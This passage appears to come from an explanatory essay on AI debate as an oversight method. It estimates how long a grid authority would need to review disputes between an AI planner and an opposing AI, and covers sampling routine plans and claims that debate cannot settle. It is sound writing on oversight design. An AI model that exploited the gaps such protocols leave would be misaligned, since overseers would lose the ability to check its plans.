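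Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes for each single-sentence claim. At that speed, the authority could review 60 disputes in 11 hours, but disputes about a power grid would take longer. At half a day each, 60 would take a team of engineers six working weeks. That is reasonable for a plan that will affect the region for decades, but impossible if the planner submits one every day. For routine plans, the authority could ask for one independent critique and the planner's reply, and hold full debates only on large plans and a random sample of the others.

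Some disputes can't be settled in a meeting. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody will ever see the coin. If the planner and its opponent disagree about the load rhythm, the engineers will have to test it on real transformers, which might take years. In the meantime, the authority can approve the rest of the plan if the planner and its opponent agree that it doesn't depend on the rhythm.
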